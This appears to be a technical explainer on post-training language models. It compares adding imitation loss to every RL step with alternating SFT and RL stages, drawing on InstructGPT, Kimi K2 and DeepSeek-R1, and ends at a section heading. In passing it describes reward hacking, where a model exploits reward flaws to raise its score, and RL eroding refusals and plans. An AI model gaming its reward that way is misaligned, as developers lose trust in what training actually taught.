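# Mixing imitation into every RL step versus alternating supervised and RL stages

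## Two ways to combine imitation and reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. After training the model on large, general text collections, developers adapt it to particular uses in a phase called post-training, mainly using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called imitation, they raise the probability of given example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), they let the model write its own responses, score them, and raise the probability of those that score well. In outcome RL, a common form, the score depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests.

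Developers usually run SFT first and RL second. SFT can teach behavior that the later reward does not measure, such as writing a readable plan, using a particular format or language, or refusing a request. RL can then weaken this approved behavior, meaning behavior the developers taught or endorsed. Joint mixing counters this by adding an imitation gradient to every RL update, so the model keeps learning from the examples throughout RL. Staged alternation instead runs long blocks of SFT and RL in turn, so a new SFT stage can repair what the last RL stage damaged. A third view is that the source of the examples matters more than the schedule.

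### A plan under an answer-only reward

In *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, Wang and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on math solutions in three tagged parts: an analysis of the problem and its pitfalls, a plan, and the worked execution. They then trained the models with RL. They warned that a model rewarded only for correct answers may keep producing a well-formed analysis but ignore it when writing the plan, so they added reward terms for plans that follow the analysis and for analyses that don't start computing too early.

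Without those terms, their Qwen3-4B model solved 46.7% of the AIME 2025 competition problems by majority vote, against 63.3% with the full reward. That is a difference of five problems out of 30, and it doesn't show whether the model had stopped using its analysis. Wang and Zhang tested use directly by swapping in the analysis of a different problem. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark dropped from 97.2% to 46.8%, so the model was relying on that text. But they ran the swap only on models trained with the full reward, so they did not measure whether an answer-only reward erodes this reliance, which their paper raises as a concern.

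In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome RL on 40 puzzle tasks and tracked two quantities. Causal importance is how much the probability of the answer changes when the written reasoning is cut short. Sufficiency is whether a second model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it can see the question. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On matrix puzzles, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a high-level plan with no worked steps. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so keeping the reasoning would have earned little extra reward.

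These models had not first learned an approved way of reasoning, and when Yu and colleagues taught one, the result reversed. They took eight of the worst tasks and fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked explanations, without the final answers. Without this SFT, sufficiency fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1 during RL. After SFT on 64 explanations, it rose to about 0.65 during RL with the same kind of answer-only reward. So outcome RL can strengthen a taught behavior, at least when the behavior helps the model get the answer right. That gives some protection to a plan that helps, but much less to a preferred language, a refusal, or a plan that mainly serves the human reader.

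### The two objectives

SFT minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an example response from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

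RL maximizes expected reward, usually minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, which is often the model as SFT left it:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over responses lies from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The penalty discourages RL from removing the plan, though perhaps only weakly. Suppose the reference model writes a plan in 99% of its responses, and RL yields a model that differs only in never writing one. The divergence is $\log(1/0.01)$, about 4.6. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a study of when models need written reasoning, uses $\beta = 0.03$ in its RL experiments, which makes the penalty over a whole response 0.14. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, dropping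 the plan improves the overall objective once it raises accuracy by more than 14 percentage points. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that many codebases for reasoning RL switch the penalty off entirely.

To improve $J$, training follows the policy gradient. Leaving the penalty aside, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

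In plain words: sample some responses, work out how much better or worse than expected each one did (its advantage, $A$), and make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for outcome RL, obtains the expectation from the samples themselves. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

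Wang and Zhang used groups of eight responses. If five are correct and three are wrong, each correct response gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the tokens of a correct response that skipped the plan get the same +0.77 as those of a careful plan that led to a correct answer, and a good plan followed by an arithmetic slip gets −1.29. The reward therefore affects planning only through its correlation with correct answers. When that correlation is weak, chance and side effects determine whether planning becomes more or less common.

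When every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero. *Ceiling of a Task* reports an extreme case in which supervised training brought the model to perfect accuracy. Every sample then earned a reward of 1, so the policy gradient vanished and RL left the model unchanged. Erosion therefore requires prompts on which the model sometimes fails.

The SFT gradient has the same form as the policy gradient, with a weight of 1 on every example and fixed text in place of fresh samples. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, rewrite it as RL with a peculiar reward: zero for any sampled response except the example itself, and one divided by the example's current probability for that. An example the model already finds likely carries a small implicit reward, and an unlikely one a huge reward.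 Because the two gradients are of one kind, a developer can simply add them. Joint mixing does so by minimizing

$$-J(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

with a mixing weight $\lambda$ for the size of the imitation term relative to the reward term.

The objectives differ more deeply in the direction of the KL divergence each one minimizes. By definition $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is the average of $\log P - \log Q$ over samples from $P$, so swapping the two distributions changes the result. If $\pi_\star$ is the distribution that produced the examples, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\star\|\pi_\theta)$, the forward direction, equals the SFT loss plus a constant. For RL, Lambert's derivation takes as target the reference model reweighted by reward,

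$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reverse direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_\star)$, then equals $-J/\beta$ plus a constant. The derivation needs a positive $\beta$, so it does not cover runs without a KL penalty.

Suppose the target contains two plan formats, each in half of the responses, and the model uses only one of them. The reverse KL divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69, because everything the model writes is reasonably likely under the target. The forward KL divergence is infinite, because half of the target's responses have probability zero under the model. Minimizing forward KL therefore trains a model to cover everything in the examples, while minimizing reverse KL allows it to cover only one part of the target. Reverse KL also uses samples only from where the model already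 puts probability, which is part of explanations of why RL tends to forget less than SFT.

### Where the training text comes from

Forward and reverse KL also differ in where the training text comes from. Text sampled from the model being trained is on-policy data, and all other text is off-policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts even responses replayed from an earlier version of the same model as off-policy. This puts text from a recent checkpoint in the same class as human demonstrations, although the checkpoint's text is probably far closer to what the current model would write.

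Rejection sampling produces much of this nearby text. In the procedure Lambert describes, a model generates several responses to each prompt, typically 10 to 30 or more, and a reward model or other filter scores them. The developer keeps the best response to each prompt, or the best prompt-response pairs overall, and fine-tunes on those with the ordinary SFT loss. Some developers pool responses from several models.

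In this procedure, the model learns only from the filter. For text that a model samples from itself, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero, so without a filter the samples would not move the model in any direction on average. Filtering for correct answers makes correct answers more likely. To protect a plan, the developer must filter for the plan too, or the selected responses will carry over any erosion that has already happened. Wang and Zhang used this kind of double filter to build their SFT data, discarding solutions that had correct answers but whose analysis broke their rules.

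### How long each block lasts

The schedules can be ordered by how long they train on one signal before switching to the other. Joint mixing is at the short end because it uses imitation and reward in the same step. Among the methods Jiang and colleagues survey, one by Zhang and colleagues adds a weighted SFT loss to a GRPO loss. Another, by Huang and colleagues, combines the two within a single response, applying imitation to the opening of a reference solution and RL to the model's own continuation.

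Step-level alternation comes next, switching between imitation and reward every step or every few steps. With small steps and plain gradient descent, it barely differs from joint mixing, because an imitation step followed by a reward step leaves the model almost where one combined step would. The two methods differ more when training alternates in short blocks of many updates, because the model has moved by the time the other objective returns. In staged alternation, each block is a separate training run with its own data, as in DeepSeek-R1, whose developers built SFT data from an RL checkpoint. A single SFT-then-RL pass, with no return to SFT, is at the far end of the range. Wang and Zhang's recipe is an example, with three passes over the SFT data followed by 500 steps of RL.

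Papers use "interleaved" for several schedules on this scale. Jiang and colleagues apply the word to ReLIFT, which combines RL with SFT on the hardest questions, and to a method by Lv and colleagues that picks SFT or RL according to how well the model's current samples score. Neither description specifies a block length. "Mixed-policy" is broader and covers any method that blends or closely interleaves demonstrations with the model's own samples within one training stage.

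Methods at the same point on the scale can also use their examples for different purposes. Some use anchor data to preserve the model's existing behavior, and others use teacher data to add skills it lacks. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, is an early case of joint mixing with anchor data. According to Lambert, its developers added a term to the RL objective for the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text because RL had lowered scores on public language benchmarks. Most of the 2025 papers on mixing use teacher data instead. As Jiang and colleagues describe in their survey, ReLIFT uses SFT to teach abilities that RL alone does not, and Yan and colleagues add outside reasoning traces to guide the model's exploration.

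Anchor examples and teacher examples act differently under the same formula. If the anchor examples resemble what the model already writes, their average gradient starts near zero and grows as the model drifts, which pulls the model back. Teacher examples have the strongest effect at the start, when the model assigns them low probability, and they may change other behavior too. Higher mathematics scores after training on a stronger model's solutions therefore show that a mixing method can teach, but not whether it would preserve existing behavior such as a plan or a refusal.

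### What "preserved" can mean

Claims that a schedule preserves behavior rely on three measurements. The one that takes the least compute is the SFT loss on the approved examples, which measures how likely the model is to produce them. Joint mixing lowers this loss directly, so a low value is close to guaranteed if $\lambda$ is large enough.

Likelihood on approved examples can also mislead badly. Suppose an approved response of 400 tokens opens with a plan, and RL cuts the probability of the plan's first token from 0.9 to 0.01 while leaving every later token as likely as before. The loss rises by $\log 90 \approx 4.5$ over the response, or 0.011 per token, which is easy to miss on a training chart, even though 99% of fresh samples now begin some other way. Zhao and colleagues distinguish whether a model reaches a given stretch of text from whether the right next token is likely once it gets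 there. Likelihood on examples mostly measures the latter, because each example places the model on the approved path at every token.

Researchers therefore need to sample responses and inspect them. Plans need particular care, because a response can contain a plan that has no effect on what follows. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a language model judge, which is instructed to break the declared plan into units and check how many the system carried out, regardless of the plan's quality or whether the task succeeded. A poor plan therefore scores well on adherence if the system follows it faithfully. Swapping the analyses, as Wang and Zhang did, and truncating the reasoning, as Yu and colleagues did, are stricter tests because they check whether the text affects what comes after it.

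In work on forgetting, "preserved" commonly means instead that a model still scores well on tests of its older abilities, for instance that a model trained on mathematics can still write code. InstructGPT used a pretraining term to preserve abilities in this sense. These scores can hold steady even when a plan disappears from the model's responses, because most benchmarks grade only the answer. They can also fall while the plan still appears in every response, if later training has damaged the knowledge the plan relies on.

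## The case for adding imitation to every RL step

Plans, formats and refusals erode during RL. An SFT stage before RL sets the model's starting point but doesn't constrain it afterwards, and an SFT stage after RL has to rebuild behavior the model has already lost. An imitation gradient in every RL update counters drift as soon as it starts, when there is least to repair.

RL also becomes less able to bring a behavior back as the behavior gets rarer. It learns only from responses the model samples, so once the model plans in 1% of its responses, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a plan. The policy gradient then rarely has a plan to reinforce, even on prompts where planning would earn more reward. Imitation doesn't have this limit, because its text comes from a dataset. More generally, Zhao and colleagues say that outside text can expose a model to behavior it would not reliably produce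 itself, while training on its own samples improves its behavior in the situations it reaches.

With anchor data, the imitation term also interferes little with RL until the model drifts. When several kinds of response earn the same reward, even a weak imitation term can make the model favor the approved kind.

### How imitation counters a rewarded shortcut

With a group of $G$ sampled responses and one example $(x^\star, y^\star)$, the combined update is

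$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x^\star)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To see what the second term does when a rewarded response departs from the examples, reduce the model to a single decision: it opens with a plan with probability $p$, or skips the plan. Let $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of planning, which training adjusts. Making a response with a plan more likely pushes $z$ up by $1-p$, and making a response without one more likely pushes $z$ down by $p$.

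If seven of the eight responses in the earlier group of five correct and three wrong open with a plan, and the one that skips it is correct, that response has an advantage of +0.77. With $p = 7/8$, the group's average gradient on $z$ is about −0.097, so RL makes planning rarer. An imitation example with a plan adds $+0.125\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this offsets only about an eighth of the RL gradient, so the imitation term does not stop the model from learning a rewarded shortcut.

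Over many updates, what matters is how much the shortcut helps on average. Let $\Delta$ be the gain in accuracy from skipping the plan. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average reward gradient on $z$ is $-\Delta\,p(1-p)$, and the imitation gradient is $\lambda(1-p)$. The two cancel at

$$p = \frac{\lambda}{\Delta}$$

If skipping the plan adds 20 percentage points of accuracy ($\Delta = 0.2$) and $\lambda = 0.1$, the model ends up planning in half of its responses. If $\lambda$ is at least as large as $\Delta$, it plans in all of them. When the behavior doesn't affect the reward, $\Delta$ is zero and any positive $\lambda$ is enough in principle. Joint mixing looks best for behaviors close to this case. For example, the language of the reasoning or the layout of an answer may make little difference to correctness, so a small imitation weight at every step could preserve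 it with almost no loss of reward.

The calculation assumes that the examples cover the same prompts as RL and always contain a plan. If the examples come from noticeably different prompts, the model can learn to plan on those but not on the RL prompts, which would still satisfy both the imitation and RL terms.

### Why a KL penalty is not a substitute

Adding imitation to every RL step lets the developer choose prompts and answers that help limit drift. Many RL runs already use a KL penalty for this, but it is computed on the model's own responses to the RL prompts. If those prompts are all math problems, the penalty never directly measures how the model answers a dangerous request. A developer who wants the model to keep refusing such requests can include them, with refusals, in the imitation data.

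The two terms also weaken differently as the reward for the shortcut grows. In the same one-decision model, a KL penalty balances the reward when the log-odds of planning have fallen by $\Delta/\beta$. Suppose the reference model plans in 99% of its responses and $\beta$ is 0.03, the value used in *Ceiling of a Task*.

| Accuracy gained by skipping the plan | Planning rate, KL penalty with $\beta = 0.03$ | Planning rate, imitation with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
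|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 99% | 100% |
| 10 points | 78% | 100% |
| 20 points | 11% | 50% |
| 50 points | under 0.001% | 20% |

A larger $\beta$ would raise the middle column, but the odds of planning under the penalty would still fall exponentially with the gain from the shortcut, while the planning rate under imitation falls only in inverse proportion to that gain. They differ because the penalty's pull on $z$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as planning disappears from the samples. At a planning rate of 1%, the penalty's pull is about 0.003, compared with 0.099 for imitation.

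The penalty has the advantage of applying to whatever the model writes. An imitation example only shows the model how to continue from approved text, so it gives no direct guidance after the model has written something unapproved. The penalty compares the model with its reference at every token, including those that follow a mistake. It also covers habits that nobody thought to write examples for, although it resists useful changes as well as harmful ones. Lambert describes mixing in supervised gradients as another form of regularization, in which the developer chooses a dataset for the model to stay close to. A developer can use this together with the penalty.

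### InstructGPT's pretraining term

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations and then training it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. The reward came from a second model trained on human rankings of responses. The RL stage lowered scores on public benchmarks compared with GPT-3, notably SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and French-to-English translation.

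To repair the losses, they added a term for the likelihood of ordinary pretraining documents $d$ and called the result PPO-ptx. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(d)\big]$$

with $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$. The coefficient $\gamma$ plays the role of the mixing weight, but 27.8 is not a guide for other projects, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward and on how the code averages each loss. The mix also contained far more supervised text than RL data. They used eight pretraining examples for each RL episode, or about two million examples over 256,000 episodes.

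The added term reduced the performance losses on every affected dataset, and the model outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. Human labelers liked its responses about as much as those from plain PPO, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts written for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested a stronger KL penalty as an alternative. They found a value of the pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ that reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP while barely reducing the reward on held-out prompts. Raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ cut that reward significantly and never fully recovered the benchmark scores. One possible explanation was that the penalty kept PPO close to the SFT model rather than to GPT-3, but measuring the KL divergence from GPT-3 gave similar results.

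This is direct evidence that a supervised term can protect something a KL penalty does not. However, the term protected general ability, using text from before any SFT, while the reward trained the approved behavior of following instructions helpfully. In the problem considered here, the reward trains ability, and the imitation term has to protect the approved behavior.

### Kimi K2's hand-picked examples

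A more recent system comes closer to that arrangement. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, trained with RL on mathematics, coding, instruction following, safety and other tasks. For each prompt, its developers sampled $K$ responses from the previous version of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and minimized

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\Big)^2\right]$$

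where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the samples and $\tau$ controls how far the model moves. The loss for a response is zero when its log-probability has changed by $(r-\bar r)/\tau$. The comparison is with the previous version of the model, so small permitted changes can add up over many rounds, and nothing in this formula pulls the model back to where SFT left it.

K2's developers then added a loss they call PTX, after InstructGPT, but replaced the random pretraining text with hand-selected, high-quality samples. They say the loss was meant to stop the model from forgetting valuable data during RL and from overfitting to the limited set of RL tasks, and they report that it substantially improved generalization across domains. Their description of the loss includes neither its coefficient nor a comparison run without it, so the report shows that a large developer found joint mixing worth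 using but not how much it contributed. K2 also had rewards for instruction following, safety and the quality of open-ended answers, so the imitation loss was not the only protection for approved behavior.

It is unclear how far the practice has spread. The abstract of *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on K2's successor, lists an SFT method and joint RL on text and images but does not describe individual loss terms. Lambert observes that regularizers other than the KL penalty often appear in one model and disappear from the next in the same line, because developers used them to stabilize an experimental setup that they could later simplify. If the imitation term disappeared in this way, it might have been a patch for a particular reward or dataset, or developers might have moved the behavior it protected into the reward.

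### Setting the strength

InstructGPT kept its imitation weight fixed, but several research methods from 2025 adjust the strength of imitation during training. They are easiest to compare by the factor each puts on the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of an example.

| Method | Factor on the example token's gradient | Imitation loss in every update? |
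|---|---|---|
| PPO-ptx | $\gamma$ | Yes |
| SRFT | proportional to $e^{-H}$ | Yes |
| CHORD, scheduled | $\mu$, reduced during training | Yes |
| CHORD, token-level | $\mu\,p_t(1-p_t)$ | Yes, but weak on very likely and very unlikely tokens |
| HPT | 1 if every sampled response fails, otherwise 0 | No |
| LUFFY | $A\,\dfrac{\kappa\,p_t}{(p_t+\kappa)^2}$ | No, the examples enter through the RL loss |

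SRFT, by Fu and colleagues, combines SFT and RL losses within each batch. Its imitation weight depends on $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's output, or how spread out its choices are, so imitation is weaker when the model is uncertain. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports several findings that RL lowers this entropy. If entropy fell from 1.0 to 0.2, $e^{-H}$ would rise from 0.37 to 0.82, so imitation would strengthen as RL narrowed the model's output. That could help preserve behavior, but only incidentally, because a model can become equally confident with or without a plan.

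CHORD, by Zhang and colleagues, minimizes $(1-\mu)\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \mu\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$. Its scheduled version starts with a high $\mu$ and lowers it, so the model first learns from an expert's solutions and then relies more on reward. This schedule suits teaching but is badly timed for preserving existing behavior, because imitation weakens as drift has more time to build up. At $\mu = 0.05$, the imitation term has about 5% of the reward term's weight. By the earlier calculation, a behavior that lowers accuracy by 10 points would then remain in about half of the responses.

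The token-level version multiplies each token's gradient by $p_t(1-p_t)$. This factor is largest for tokens with a probability near 50%, and it keeps very unlikely expert tokens from changing the model abruptly. The drawback for anchor data is that the method resists mild erosion but does little against severe erosion. If RL has pushed the first token of a plan down to a probability of 1%, plain imitation pulls on its log-odds with a strength of 0.99, and the token-level weight cuts that to about 0.01.

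HPT, by Lv and colleagues, chooses between SFT and RL for each prompt. In its simplest form, it imitates an example only when every sample fails and uses RL otherwise. A batch can contain both kinds of prompt, so one update may include both gradients, but the imitation gradient disappears as the model improves. With eight samples per prompt, a model that succeeds 10% of the time fails all eight in 43% of cases, compared with 0.4% for a model that succeeds half the time.

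LUFFY, by Yan and colleagues, places an expert's solution in the same group as the model's own samples and gives it an advantage, as if the model had written it. In the RL loss, it replaces the expert token's probability $p$ with

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant. Differentiating gives the factor in the table. Without $f$ the factor would be $A\,p$, so tokens the model finds unlikely, which are often the ones it has yet to learn, would receive almost no push. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a token at 1% gets a factor of 0.083 in place of 0.01, and a token at 90% gets 0.09 in place of 0.9.

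The advantage $A$ still controls the whole expression. Suppose a group contains seven samples from the model and one correct expert solution. If all seven fail, GRPO gives the expert solution an advantage of 2.65. If all seven succeed, its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

HPT and LUFFY switch imitation off on prompts that the model reliably solves, so neither would correct a model that has learned to get the right answer without using its plan. ReLIFT and Prefix-RFT, which has the model continue the opening of an expert solution, also don't apply a separate imitation loss in every update. Of the 2025 research methods covered here, only SRFT and CHORD are strictly joint mixing.

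These methods did not aim to preserve existing behavior. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) lists SRFT, HPT, LUFFY, ReLIFT and Prefix-RFT as sharing one training set of about 46,000 math problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. In the main comparison, all five started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a separate SFT stage, so there was no previously taught behavior to protect.

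### Practical objections

The most immediate difficulty is choosing $\lambda$. By the earlier calculation, the right value depends on how much reward the model loses by choosing the approved behavior. Developers rarely know that amount, which changes as the model learns and differs between a refusal and a plan. A single weight for all examples will be too weak for some behaviors or stronger than necessary for others.

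Response length complicates the choice further. If the loss averages over all tokens in a batch, a 20-token refusal carries 1% of the weight of a 2,000-token solution. Averaging within each example first would give them equal weight. Limozin and colleagues found that some open-source training frameworks averaged each mini-batch separately and then averaged the results, so a token counted for more in a mini-batch with fewer tokens.

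A further objection is that the two gradients may conflict, so that each partly undoes the other's work. But partial conflict is manageable. Let $R$ be the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the imitation gradient, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. When $c$ is negative, a sufficiently small step along their weighted sum improves both objectives if

$$|c|\,R < \lambda < \frac{R}{|c|}$$

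With gradients of equal length and $c = -0.5$, any weight between 0.5 and 2 works. The range is empty only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but it moves during training. If the reward gradient shrinks to a fifth of its length, the range becomes 0.1 to 0.4, and a fixed weight of 1 lowers the expected reward. This is a good argument for adjusting the weight, though none of the methods above measures the angle between the gradients. Adam, a common optimizer that Ouyang and colleagues used, rescales its updates by the recent size of the gradients, so a large imitation term can slow learning from reward even when the gradients don't conflict.

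An imitation term needs less extra memory than one might expect because it doesn't require a second model. A KL penalty against a fixed reference normally does require a second copy of the model to score each sample, which takes about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. The imitation term does need extra forward and backward passes over the examples, but Ouyang and colleagues computed the RL and imitation gradients one after the other and accumulated them in the same buffers, so the two batches did not have to be in memory at once. The main drawback is the added training time, which was substantial with their eight examples per episode.

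Stale examples are harder to deal with. The developer usually writes or collects them before RL, when the model is weaker. Suppose each example contains a plan followed by a full solution. As the model learns better ways to solve problems through RL, the imitation term keeps pulling it back toward the old solutions as well as the plans. Applying the imitation loss only to the plan's tokens avoids much of this, but a plan can also become outdated if the model has since learned a better method. Examples of refusals and language choices should become outdated more slowly.

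Repetition adds to the problem when the set is small. At 64 examples per update, 500 updates draw 32,000 examples, so a hand-picked set of 1,000 would be repeated 32 times. InstructGPT avoided this by drawing on its large pretraining corpus, but nobody has a corpus of that size for a particular style of planning. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that RL can repair some of the damage SFT does to performance on unfamiliar tasks, but not all of it once SFT has overfitted the model. Fresh examples would address both staleness and repetition, and the natural source is the improving model's own outputs, filtered for correct answers and good plans. A developer who does this has to pause at intervals to sample from a recent checkpoint and rebuild the dataset, which is much of the work of staged alternation.

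## The case for alternating supervised and RL stages

Alternating stages allows the approved behavior to slip during a long block of RL, as long as the next SFT stage restores it. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that they needed both kinds of stage. RL let the model find ways of reasoning that human examples don't contain. SFT covered tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build and RL is prone to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward to raise its score.

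### DeepSeek-R1's four stages

Guo and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It also scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a required output format, compared with 58.6% for the base model.

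For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and began with SFT on thousands of "cold-start" examples. The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, then tidied the text and translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, as examples for a model to follow in rewriting the rest, and then checked the model's versions. This stage produced a checkpoint called Dev1.

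The first RL stage turned Dev1 into Dev2. At each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and GRPO rewarded correct answers and reasoning in a single language. The KL penalty was very weak, with $\beta = 0.001$, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the current one. By the earlier calculation, dropping a plan that the reference model writes 99% of the time would reduce the reward by 0.0046, which half a percentage point of extra accuracy would offset.

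The developers then used rejection sampling, drawing several responses to each prompt from Dev2 and keeping about 600,000 correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, partly from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. SFT on the combined set produced Dev3. This stage took roughly 12,600 to 18,900 updates, at 128 examples per update and two to three passes over the data.

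The second RL stage ran for 1,700 steps and produced R1. Reward models for helpfulness and safety scored responses to general requests, but only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. Guo and colleagues document an example in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

### What each stage gained and lost

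Guo and colleagues tested every checkpoint on the same benchmarks. The table gives a selection.

| Benchmark | Dev1 (first SFT) | Dev2 (first RL) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (second RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating, competitive programming | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
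| IF-Eval, explicit instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard, open-ended requests | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exam questions | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| C-SimpleQA, Chinese factual questions | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The cold-start model scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval but 19 points lower on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to the small size of the cold-start set. The first RL stage recovered 15 of those 19 points and left IF-Eval almost unchanged, though ArenaHard fell by about 4 points.

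The second SFT stage raised Aider-Polyglot by 19 points, which the paper attributes to the stage's general and software-engineering data. It also lowered C-Eval by 5.5 points and SimpleQA by 3.3, but the final RL stage recovered both losses. The RL stage's largest gains were on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval. The ArenaHard gain may overstate the improvement because the helpfulness reward model was trained on preferences that DeepSeek-V3 generated using ArenaHard's prompt format.

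These results are consistent with the case for alternation, but they don't show that alternation caused the gains. Each stage changed both the data and the objective, and the comparison has no run that skipped the second SFT stage or used joint mixing. The benchmarks also don't measure readability. The best evidence that readability declined during the first RL stage is the developers' remark that the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", which led them to remove reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks before the second SFT stage.

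### The language reward

R1's developers did not leave language to the SFT stages alone. In both RL stages they added a reward equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the target language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

They added this directly to the other rewards, so a response with a fifth of its words in the wrong language lost 0.2. That is the same loss as a 20-percentage-point drop in the chance of a correct answer, and it is a far stronger influence than the KL penalty.

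Guo and colleagues ran RL with and without this reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had already fine-tuned on data from the R1 project. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

This is a direct observation of RL eroding an approved behavior after SFT. But a reward was protecting the behavior during RL, so R1 is a less clean example of alternation. Such a reward is practical when a simple program can check the behavior, for example by counting words in the wrong language. It is harder to write a program that checks whether a plan is sound and readable, so a developer has more reason to use an SFT stage for plans.

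### The second SFT stage restarts from the base model

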